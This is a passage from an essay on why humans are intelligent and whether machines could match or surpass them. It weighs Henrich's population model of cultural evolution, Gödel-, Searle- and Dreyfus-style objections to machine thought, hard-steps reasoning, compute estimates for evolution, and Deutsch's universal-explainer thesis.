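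Genetics also counts against language having evolved in a single step. A helpful new mutation begins in one person and usually disappears by chance. If it increases the number of surviving children by a small fraction s, its chance of spreading through a large population is only about 2s, so a mutation with a 1% advantage vanishes 98% of the time. Mutations with huge advantages are more likely to spread, but they are extremely rare. Bart de Boer and colleagues weighed these two effects in 2020 and found that a moderate number of mutations, each with a moderate benefit, was the likelier route. A single lucky mutation remains possible, since language evolved only once as far as we know, but a single-step account needs strong evidence.

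Direct evidence of when language began is scarce because speech does not fossilise. But children from any population can learn any language, so the ability probably existed before populations began to separate. In 2025 Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues combined 15 genetic studies and put the earliest separation at about 135,000 years ago. The ability is therefore probably at least that old, and could be much older.

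Neandertals are the main reason to think that language is older than our species. Their ancestors separated from ours more than half a million years ago, yet their version of *FOXP2*, a gene that causes severe speech problems when damaged, had the same two changes that distinguish the human protein from a chimpanzee's. *On the antiquity of language* argues that Neandertals had language too, and that their simpler technology reflects their small numbers. In Europe they had perhaps a tenth of the population of the modern humans who followed them. But sharing one gene that matters for speech does not prove that Neandertals could nest one phrase inside another.

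Archaeologists often look for evidence of language in beads, pigments and engravings, since people who use symbols in one medium probably use them in others. But many peoples make few symbols that last. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, examined the belongings of three African forager groups, all with fully modern minds and languages, and found that these belongings would leave little trace of symbolic behaviour. The oldest engravings therefore give only another latest possible date for the origin of language.

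If people could talk 500,000 years ago, they talked for hundreds of thousands of years before they planted crops or built cities. That would weaken the claim that language made humans dominant at once.

### Learning from one another

The cultural intelligence hypothesis, which Herrmann and colleagues tested on toddlers and apes, could explain the delay. If people stand out mainly for their ability to learn, what they can do depends on how much there is to learn, and the first people with this ability had little to learn.

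Michael Tomasello, a co-author of those tests, argued in 1999 that the roughly six million years since human and chimpanzee ancestors separated were too short for evolution to produce language, mathematics, complex tools and other human abilities one by one. One change in how people learn from each other could have led to all of them, because culture changes much faster than genes. This is a good reason to look for one change instead of dozens, but it does not show which one, and Berwick and Chomsky could make the same argument for Merge.

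Humans' talent for culture may consist of copying others faithfully, even when some steps seem pointless. In a 2005 experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box, with some pointless steps included. When the box was transparent, so that anyone could see which steps did nothing, the chimpanzees skipped those steps but the children copied everything. Copying everything was less efficient in this task, but it is a better way to pass on techniques that nobody fully understands. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian desert and lived on nardoo, a fern that local people ate safely because they prepared it in a way that removed a toxin. The explorers were no less intelligent than the local people, but they had not learned this method, and they starved.

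The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares cumulative culture to a ratchet, since a group tends to keep a useful innovation once it has spread. It uses the term "collective brain" for the many minds that build a group's shared knowledge. On this view, a group's abilities depend on how many people share ideas and how accurately they copy them, as well as on how clever each person is.

### Henrich's model

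Henrich (2004) expressed this idea mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Suppose N people learn to make fishing nets, each trying to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most learners do worse than the expert, but their results vary, and occasionally one does better through luck or experiment. The parameter α measures how far the typical learner falls short, and β measures how widely learners' results spread.

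Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. Two of its properties do all the work:

- Its average lies above its peak by εβ, where ε is about 0.577. The peak of the learners' results is α below the expert, so their average is α − εβ below the expert.
- The best of N people is ahead of the group's average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm.

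Copying the expert therefore raises the average by β ln N, and mistakes lower it by α − εβ. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill improves when Δz is above zero and decays when it is below. Setting it to zero gives the critical number of learners:

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

The critical number of learners is about 616 if α/β is 7 and about 4,550 if it is 9. A higher ratio means that the skill is harder to copy, and each extra point multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. At the critical size, there is only about a 43% chance that any learner in a generation will surpass the expert, and these occasional gains are just enough to make up for the losses in the other generations.

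In the model, a skill decays if everyone makes the same mistake, because α is large and β is small. But if people make very different mistakes, some will be improvements that the next generation can copy.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain the loss of technology in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools three to one 7,000 years ago and fifteen to one 4,000 years ago, and then the bone tools disappeared. Fish bones also disappeared from the island's sites about 3,800 years ago, though one archaeologist has suggested that the bones came from the stomachs of seals.

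Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, left out children, and assumed that men and women learned different skills. That left 800 to 1,000 learners for any one skill. By his equation, 800 learners can maintain a skill with a ratio up to about 7.3, while 4,000 can maintain one up to about 8.9. If isolation reduced the pool of learners from 4,000 to 800, skills with ratios between those values would have decayed, and easier ones would have survived or improved. Tasmanian stone tools did improve a little. The model assumes every human group has the same mental abilities, so it explains the losses without supposing that Tasmanians were less intelligent.

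Henrich's best evidence against the obvious alternative, that Tasmanians did not need the missing tools on a cold island, is Tierra del Fuego, which is colder. The Ona and Yahgan peoples there had bows, barbed spears, nets and tailored skins. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had regular contact with the mainland to the north. Henrich also pointed to the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on tropical islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. They tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging groups.

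Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and the example. They argued that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The same people went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and shell necklaces, which are harder to make. If the model were right, the baskets should have disappeared before the bone points. The objection is serious because many of the other missing tools may never have reached Tasmania, and the absence of a tool that people never had is not evidence that isolation makes them lose skills.

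Vaesen and colleagues also doubted that learners copy the best person available. In many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents, and the link between population and skill disappears if everyone does. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the 2004 paper had already covered this. If a share p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, the equation becomes

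Δz = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)]

Change is slower, but the critical population is the same unless p is zero. Studies of foragers suggest that p is above zero, because people learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is visibly better. The reply is right given its new equation, but that equation assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they did lose skill, the critical population would be larger.

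Other critics questioned the model's numbers and its definition of complexity. Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, argued that the model works only if the best people are implausibly skilled. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less if complexity means how much the parts of a technique depend on one another, instead of how hard the technique is to copy.

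The evidence from living and historical societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival cause, and only two supported population size. According to *Expanding the causal menu*, the risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools better than population density does. But Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. Collard is also one of the critics, so this result goes against his own position.

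Henrich and colleagues replied that most of these studies counted the wrong thing, because the model concerns the number of people who share information. A small band that trades with its neighbours may belong to a very large group of people who learn from one another. This is a fair reading of the model, but it makes the model harder to test, since researchers rarely know who talked to whom.

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving and improving their designs. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports similar results from other experiments, and also that improvements accumulated better when participants could teach or talk. Group size can therefore affect how well people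 preserve and build on skills, but how much of human history this explains is still open, and Tasmania is poor evidence for it.

### How the explanations combine

Henrich's equation also shows how language, brains and population could work together. Teaching by talking should reduce α, because a learner can ask why a knot goes where it does. If language lowered α/β from 9 to 7 for some skill, the number of learners needed to maintain it would fall from about 4,550 to about 616, and a population of 1,000 that had been losing the skill would begin to improve it. Larger brains might have the same effect by improving memory and attention. A population could therefore cross the threshold between losing a skill and improving it without a sudden change in the brain.

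The causes could also reinforce one another. Better techniques, such as cooking, provide energy for a larger brain, which can learn better techniques. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* describes human brain growth as a set of such cycles, some within one lifetime and others across generations. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2021) proposes that culture developed in steps as earlier hominins took up the hunter-gatherer way of life.

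Deaf children in Nicaragua provide some evidence of how inborn ability and culture interact. Before the late 1970s, most of them lived apart and had only gestures worked out with their families. When new schools brought them together, they created a sign language, and younger children who learned it from older ones made its grammar more systematic. No adult taught them that grammar, so they must have relied on considerable inborn ability, but none of them had produced the full language alone.

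The explanations differ most in what they predict about a human without any culture. If the advantage came from scale, meaning more ordinary primate brain tissue, an isolated human should still be much cleverer than a chimpanzee. Berwick and Chomsky attribute the advantage to a single operation that a brain either has or lacks, so a brain could grow without acquiring it, and an isolated human who had it could still think in nested structures. According to the cultural account, the brain contributes a modest ability and inclination to copy other people faithfully, but most of the advantage comes from what earlier generations worked out and the number of people who maintain that knowledge. An isolated human would have little of this advantage, while any learner that could absorb the knowledge, perhaps even a machine, would start with most of it.

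## Could anything in human thought be impossible for a machine?

Larger brains, language and culture are natural causes of human intelligence, so an engineer might reproduce their effects. But some philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists argue that parts of human thought are beyond any machine, however large it is and however much it learns. If they are right, an artificial successor might be impossible.

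In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts arguments that machines cannot match human thought by their main claim. Some people hold that human thought is not computation. Others hold that no computer could do it, that none could do it in a feasible time, or that no machine could learn it from a feasible amount of data.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, answer all these objections with one argument in *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They write that brains are made of parts, and that the parts nobody understands yet are not magic. Even if some feature of biological reasoning were very hard to build, a machine could do the same work differently, as Deep Blue did when it found winning chess moves by a method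 quite unlike Garry Kasparov's. They care about whether machines become able to predict and steer the world. Their argument answers some of the objections much better than others.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply to produce theorems. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that the limit binds machines but not minds. The mathematician Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It runs as follows:

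1. Suppose that a machine, F, can prove exactly what a human mathematician can prove. Because F follows fixed rules, it is a formal system.
2. Gödel showed how to write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F cannot prove it.
3. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then F cannot prove G, and so G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, which F cannot prove.
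5. The same reasoning works for any F, so no machine can match the mathematician.

The mistake is in step 4. The mathematician has shown only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove that too, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. To conclude that G is true, she must also know that F is consistent. Since F is supposed to match her own reasoning, she must know that her own reasoning is consistent. But Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if she is a machine, she can believe that she is consistent but cannot prove it. Lucas and Penrose can credit her with that knowledge only by assuming that she is not a machine, which is what they set out to show.

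Mathematicians can also be wrong about whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years constructing a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902, when the second volume was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in the system. Lucas replied that people correct their contradictions when they find them, but a machine could do that as well. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that people can never solve, and he did not claim to have proved which.

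Penrose also proposed that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, probably quantum effects in tiny tubes inside neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such quantum states would last less than a trillionth of a second, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Even if Penrose is right about the physics, an engineer might build a device that uses the same processes. Penrose accepted that people might one day construct conscious objects, though he doubted we would call them machines.

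Soares and Yudkowsky's reply only partly succeeds. A machine that could never recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence might still run a laboratory or an army. But Penrose saw the mathematician's insight as one case of a general power of understanding, and a machine without that power might have no other way to do the work people do with it. The better reason to reject Penrose's argument is that it assumes its conclusion.

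### Searle on understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook. People outside push Chinese characters under the door. Searle knows no Chinese, but the rulebook tells him which characters to send back, and his answers are so good that the people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, without understanding the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program, whichever program it is, cannot by itself produce understanding.

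The most common reply is that Searle is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two minds, and that the one that understood Chinese could not talk to the other in English. Whether this seems absurd to someone depends largely on what they already believe about minds.

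Searle believed that machines could think. He regarded the brain as one, and thought that another machine with the same causal powers could understand things too. More importantly, he assumed that the Chinese room's answers were as good as a Chinese speaker's. If the room gave military advice, the lack of understanding inside it would not make an enemy any safer. Soares and Yudkowsky's reply therefore fully answers this objection. Searle's argument matters more to people who would welcome machines as humanity's heirs, since machines that understood nothing would be poor heirs.

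### Dreyfus and the body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI researchers of his day were wrong to treat intelligence as a matter of following rules. A rule for behaving in a restaurant, such as waiting to be seated, does not apply if the building is on fire or if you work there. A rule that lists those exceptions will have exceptions of its own, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies and needs and have grown up in a human world, so they can see what matters in a situation without working it out.

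The philosopher Jerry Fodor worried about a related difficulty, the frame problem, which is how to tell which of your beliefs a new fact affects. Guerzhoy notes that the general form of this problem is computationally intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer can solve large cases. But people often overlook things that turn out to be relevant, and Fodor did not claim that they always solve the problem exactly, so a machine would only need to do about as well as they do.

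Dreyfus was largely right about programs made of explicit rules. Neural networks, which learn from examples, avoid the regress because nobody has to write the rules down. By 1992 Dreyfus had accepted this, but he thought a network would generalise as people do only if it had something like a human body and human needs. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a newer version of the argument in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When an islander under attack from a bear asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

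Guerzhoy points out that large neural networks can in principle represent a very wide range of mechanisms, including models of how the world works. He therefore reads many objections like these as claims about what a machine can learn from its data. That makes them less absolute, because engineers can add video, sensors and robots if text is not enough. Children born unable to move their limbs still learn to talk and reason, so the body must contribute more than practice at moving. Dreyfus could answer that such children still have human needs and live among people who care for them.

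Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that the brain is too complex for any mathematical model to predict, so nobody could engineer its equivalent. But evolution produced brains without any mathematical model of them.

The reply that a machine could do the same work differently is weakest against Dreyfus, because he denied that there was another way to do it. Chess is an imperfect counterexample. Dreyfus was scornful of chess programs and lost to one in 1967. Thirty years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second, which no human does. However, the rules of chess fit on a page, and everything relevant is on the board. Only tests on open-ended tasks, where the relevant facts are not laid out in advance, can show whether machines can manage without a body.

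### A proof that machines cannot learn to be human-like

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have proved mathematically that building human-level AI by machine learning is intractable. They accepted that human thought is a form of computation and that the right program therefore exists, so their claim is about how hard it is to find.

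They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages that no real engineer has. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, all free of errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would:

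Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in s. If 25 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and A must do better than that by ε(n), where n is the length of the situation's description. This margin can be small and can shrink as n increases, but not too fast. Ingenia also does not have to succeed every time she tries.

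Van Rooij and colleagues called this problem AI-by-Learning and argued by contradiction:

1. Take a puzzle in which each example is a string of 0s and 1s with an answer, also 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is the case is intractable.
2. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for solving AI-by-Learning.
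3. Give her method the puzzle's examples instead of human data, with the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
4. Run it several times and test the best resulting program on new examples. If the program beats chance, a perfect program exists, and otherwise it does not.
5. This would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the flaw in step 3. The method in step 2 only had to learn from human behaviour, but step 3 assumes that it can learn from any examples. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s. It leaves open whether a fast method can learn what people do.

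His simplest argument is that the same proof would rule out things that machines already do. If human behaviour is replaced with the labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, every step of the proof works equally well, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The proof would even imply that a machine could not learn to tell bright images from dark ones. A problem that is hard in general can have easy cases. For example, it is hard to tell whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together, but easy if each condition mentions only two things.

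Human behaviour may be one of the easy cases because it has so much structure. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey grammar. Learning methods also have built-in assumptions, which help when they suit the data, as the assumptions of image-recognition networks suit photographs. People with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure, including encrypting a message with a secret key, and someone might use this fact to try to repair the proof. However, no other person could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key, any more than a machine could.

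Guerzhoy did not prove that machines can learn human behaviour, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues also warned people impressed by existing systems that the systems look human only until somebody tests them rigorously. They allowed that very simple situations might be manageable. But a result of this kind does not give the size at which a problem becomes unmanageable, so engineers could not use even a sound version to work out how far they could get.

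Soares and Yudkowsky's reply is somewhat persuasive even if the proof can be repaired. Ingenia has to imitate people, and a machine could be better than people at science or war without behaving much like them. Van Rooij and colleagues extended their conclusion to language, reasoning and other broad abilities, but they still measured success by similarity to humans. Showing that no machine could learn to reach difficult goals in its own way would require a separate proof.

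The existence of people is another difficulty for the view that the task is intractable. Guerzhoy argued in 2026 that if a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human language, and producing them is computationally intractable, then either computer scientists are wrong to believe that some problems have answers that are easy to check but very hard to find (P ≠ NP), or something astronomically unlikely happened on Earth. He thought it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to accept such an unlikely event.

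### The argument from evolution

The most popular argument that engineers can build general intelligence starts from the existence of people. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared machine intelligence to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and that if evolution can do that, engineers probably can too before long.

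Evolution kept whatever helped animals to reproduce, and a bigger brain often did not, because it needs more food and takes longer to mature. Engineers can plan ahead, select for intelligence directly and abandon designs that lead nowhere. This suggests that they should need much less time than evolution did, but it does not show that a path to human intelligence was easy to find.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) shows why we cannot infer from our own existence how likely intelligence is to evolve. Intelligence like ours might eventually evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10^1000 of them. In both cases, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved, so finding ourselves on such a planet does not tell us which case is true. This also weakens Guerzhoy's case against luck, because an event can be astronomically unlikely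 on any given planet and still be certain to have happened in the past of anyone who wonders about it.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, ten people come into being, and if it lands tails, a thousand do, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in room 7. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who exists. A room number of ten or below is certain after heads and has a 1% chance after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. That favours tails by 100 to 1 before you see the number, so the two effects cancel, leaving even odds.

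The self-indication assumption makes the argument from evolution very strong, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains far more observers. It favours easy intelligence over the one-in-10^1000 case by a factor of about 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom observed that someone who accepts it should bet ten billion dollars against one cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one. They thought it understandable that people would object to such confidence from so little evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is not evidence on this question, so its supporters have to look for facts that observers would not be certain to find.

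### Crows and octopuses

Some animals only distantly related to humans are also intelligent. Any observer must have intelligent ancestors, but other lineages need not have evolved intelligence, so the fact that some did is evidence about how hard it is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If evolution reached this level more than once, it probably did not need extraordinary luck to get there from a worm.

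This restores only part of the argument from evolution. The worm already had a nervous system, which evolved once in these animals' ancestry and may have been very unlikely to evolve. It may also have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible later. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lines of animals, but all of them rely on a family of light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had. A crow's brain may work in a way that could never be enlarged into a human one, just as a faster computer can't turn a chess program into a general intelligence.

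Crows also don't show us how far their intelligence is from ours. Shulman listed three possibilities in his slides. Human-level intelligence might evolve fairly easily, the final stretch from the level of a crow or a chimpanzee might be very hard, or the common ancestor might have had an unusually fortunate kind of brain. Only humans have reached that level, which might suggest that the final stretch is hard, but the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans took over the niche of the dominant tool-user, and every other hominin is extinct.

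### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter found more evidence in the timing of evolution. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of roughly ten billion years. Nobody knows how long intelligence typically takes to evolve, but if it took much less time than the Sun's life, we should expect to live on a younger planet. If the two times were about equal, that would be a strange coincidence, because biology and the physics of stars seem unrelated. Carter chose the remaining explanation, that intelligence typically takes much longer than the Sun's life to evolve, so it rarely evolves at all and usually arrives late where it does.

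He proposed that our ancestors passed through one or more hard steps. A hard step, as his later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines it, is a necessary development that was against the odds in the time available. The chance of completing n of them in a time t is proportional to tⁿ. So if T is the whole period in which a planet can support life, then among the planets where intelligence evolves, the share on which it does so by time t is

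(t / T)ⁿ

Geologists now expect the Sun to make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, much sooner than Carter assumed. With 1.1 billion years left out of 5.5 billion, humans arrived 80% of the way through. If there were seven hard steps, 21% (0.8⁷) of planets with intelligent life would have produced it this early. With 20 steps the figure is about 1%, and with 100 it is 0.00000002%. The number of hard steps is therefore probably small.

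If all the hard evolutionary steps happened in time, they should be spread about evenly, however unlikely each one was. The economist Robin Hanson compared this to a burglar with an hour to pick several locks. Among burglars who succeed, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a hundred will both have taken about the same fraction of an hour on average. Two hard steps are therefore unlikely to fall close together. If there were five and the last one came with humans, the chance that another also fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about half a percent.

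The usual candidates for improbable steps in the evolution of human intelligence are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Most of them don't matter to an engineer, because building a computer doesn't require repeating them. Only the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, and whatever luck went into the first nervous systems, could be a real obstacle to AI.

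Hard-step reasoning leaves room for one very unlikely event on the way from apes to humans, but hardly for several. Berwick and Chomsky's explanation for the human advantage, in which a single rewiring gave one person the ability to combine concepts without limit, fits this best. However, a step that was hard for evolution can be easy for an engineer. It might take an enormously lucky mutation to produce a brain that applies an operation to its own results, while a student programmer can write a function that does so in a few lines.

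In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, Mills, Macalady and colleagues questioned whether there were any hard steps. Carter had found it difficult to imagine why intelligence would be delayed if it was easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues, who study how life and the planet changed together, suggested that each development happened fairly soon, by geological standards, after the planet became suitable for it. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live permanently, and the air has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, though less of it.

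They also argued that a development that happened only once was not necessarily unlikely. The first organisms to evolve it may have taken the available living space or changed the planet so that no others could follow. Or it may have happened several times, with only one line surviving. Plants and algae descend from a cell that captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had separately captured one 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago we might never have learned of them.

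Mills and colleagues did not claim to have refuted Carter, and they admitted that the changes in the planet might have been unlikely too. Oxygen also cannot fully explain the last step, because after the air became breathable for humans, it took another 400 million years for any animal to build a civilisation, and only one has. Still, Carter's conclusion depended on there being no good reason for a delay, and they have supplied one. If they are right, something like human intelligence was a probable result on a planet like ours, and the argument from evolution recovers much of its force.

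### How much computation did evolution use?

In a more literal version of the argument, engineers would simulate evolution on a computer and select for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take. They assumed that about 10^25 neurons were alive at any one time, counting all animals, and that the simulation would cover a billion years of their activity in one year. The computer would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron was. The fastest computer at the time could perform 10^16. They thought that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

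Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in 2020. She multiplied about 10^25 operations per second, for all the nervous systems alive at once, by the roughly 10^16 seconds since neurons evolved, which gives about 10^41 operations. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 used a few times 10^26 operations.

| | Operations (rough) |
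|---|---|
| A human brain over 30 years, by Cotra's estimate | 10^24 |
| The largest AI training runs of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates | a few × 10^26 |
| All nervous systems since they evolved, by Cotra's estimate | 10^41 |

Evolution's total is therefore several hundred trillion times as large as a recent training run. This does not show that AI systems are that far from human intelligence. Cotra used the figure as roughly an upper limit, because if everything else failed, engineers could repeat what evolution did. Most of evolution's computation went to animals that were not becoming more intelligent, and Shulman and Bostrom thought a better-designed search might reduce the total by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 15 orders of magnitude would bring 10^41 down to the size of a present-day run, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

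Because of the same selection effect, 10^41 operations is a safe upper limit only if Earth was not unusually lucky. If only one planet in a million with nervous systems went on to produce human-level intelligence, an engineer who repeated evolution would expect to need a million attempts, or 10^47 operations. The 10^41 figure also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, though an engineer might use a much simpler one.

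The comparison with a single human life is also hard to interpret. Recent training runs have used hundreds of times as much computation as a brain does in 30 years, but a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. An AI system lacks that inheritance but trains on an enormous amount of human writing, which contains much of what thousands of generations worked out. Evolution had no such writing to draw on, so its 10^41 operations do not show how much computation a machine needs if it can learn from people.

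## Is there room for minds far more capable than ours?

Nobody has shown that a machine cannot match human thought. But a successor that only matched people would be much less alarming than one that far surpassed them, and there may be a limit to how far it could surpass them. Some people think no mind could surpass ours in one important sense, because none could understand anything that humans cannot.

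### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, makes the boldest claim of this kind. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. Anything that can think in this sense is a person to him, whether it is biological or artificial. He calls such beings universal explainers, and he argues as follows:

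1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a certain basic set of operations can imitate any other computer, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is a computer of this kind.
4. People can therefore think anything that an artificial mind can think, unless they run out of time or memory.
5. Technology can give them more of both.

The second step is a standard result that goes back to Alan Turing. Because of it, a cheap laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and storage.

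The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that other beings might grasp ideas as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch answered that any special equipment in their brains would itself be a computer. He added that an artificial device could do the same job inside a human brain if it sent the right signals to the right neurons.

The weak point is the move from imitating a mind to thinking its thoughts. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that about 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match what a brain does. A person doing one operation a second with pen and paper would need about 30 million years to reproduce one second of the brain's activity. She might understand none of it, just as Searle could follow his rulebook without understanding Chinese. Deutsch can avoid this problem only through the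 fifth step, by making the extra hardware part of the person. But if people need a machine's speed and memory to follow its thoughts, there is a lot of room for minds more capable than the unaided brain. Patel also doubted that anyone could easily expand a brain's speed and memory. If he is right, machines might keep their advantage for a long time.

Deutsch guessed that a human mind could be installed in an ape by making intricate changes to its neurons, because people never use most of their memory at any one moment. If so, the ape's brain is universal hardware too, yet no ape has ever explained anything. Universal hardware therefore guarantees very little about what a mind can do, and a better program might give a machine the kind of advantage over people that the human program gives people over apes.

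Deutsch would reply that a mind either can create explanations or cannot, and that there is no higher level of ability. Patel questioned this central claim, suggesting that the ability might come in degrees and citing a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle. Deutsch thought the cat's genes contained enough knowledge to deal with unfamiliar surroundings, and pointed out that no cat can tell a story. Patel also mentioned a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch attributed this to their culture and what they wanted to learn. He may be right about many of them, but he explains nearly every difference between people as software, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against him.

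Deutsch also has to explain why universal explainers invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. He argues that early societies suppressed new ideas so relentlessly that adults could no longer imagine having any, but he infers this suppression mainly from the lack of progress. Henrich's model explains the delay without suppression, since small, isolated groups lose skills about as fast as they gain them. Deutsch rejects population as the main cause because ancient Athens achieved so much with so few people, but Athenians traded and argued with people from all over the Mediterranean.

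Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, defends a more modest version that does not depend on the theory of computation. Humans went from having no science to having science, and from having no technology that builds on itself to having a great deal. He thinks neither change can happen twice. Physicists already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a better mind could add only a little precision. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish don't understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can reason about minds in general, including minds better than their own.

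This argument is persuasive about subjects that already exist, since nobody can discover evolution again, but we can list only the discoveries that somebody has already made. A notation for whole numbers can express infinitely many of them but no fractions, and its users might not notice that anything was missing until they had to divide a loaf. Deutsch could fairly answer that people did invent fractions, but he has not proved that people could reach every idea that some possible mind could have.

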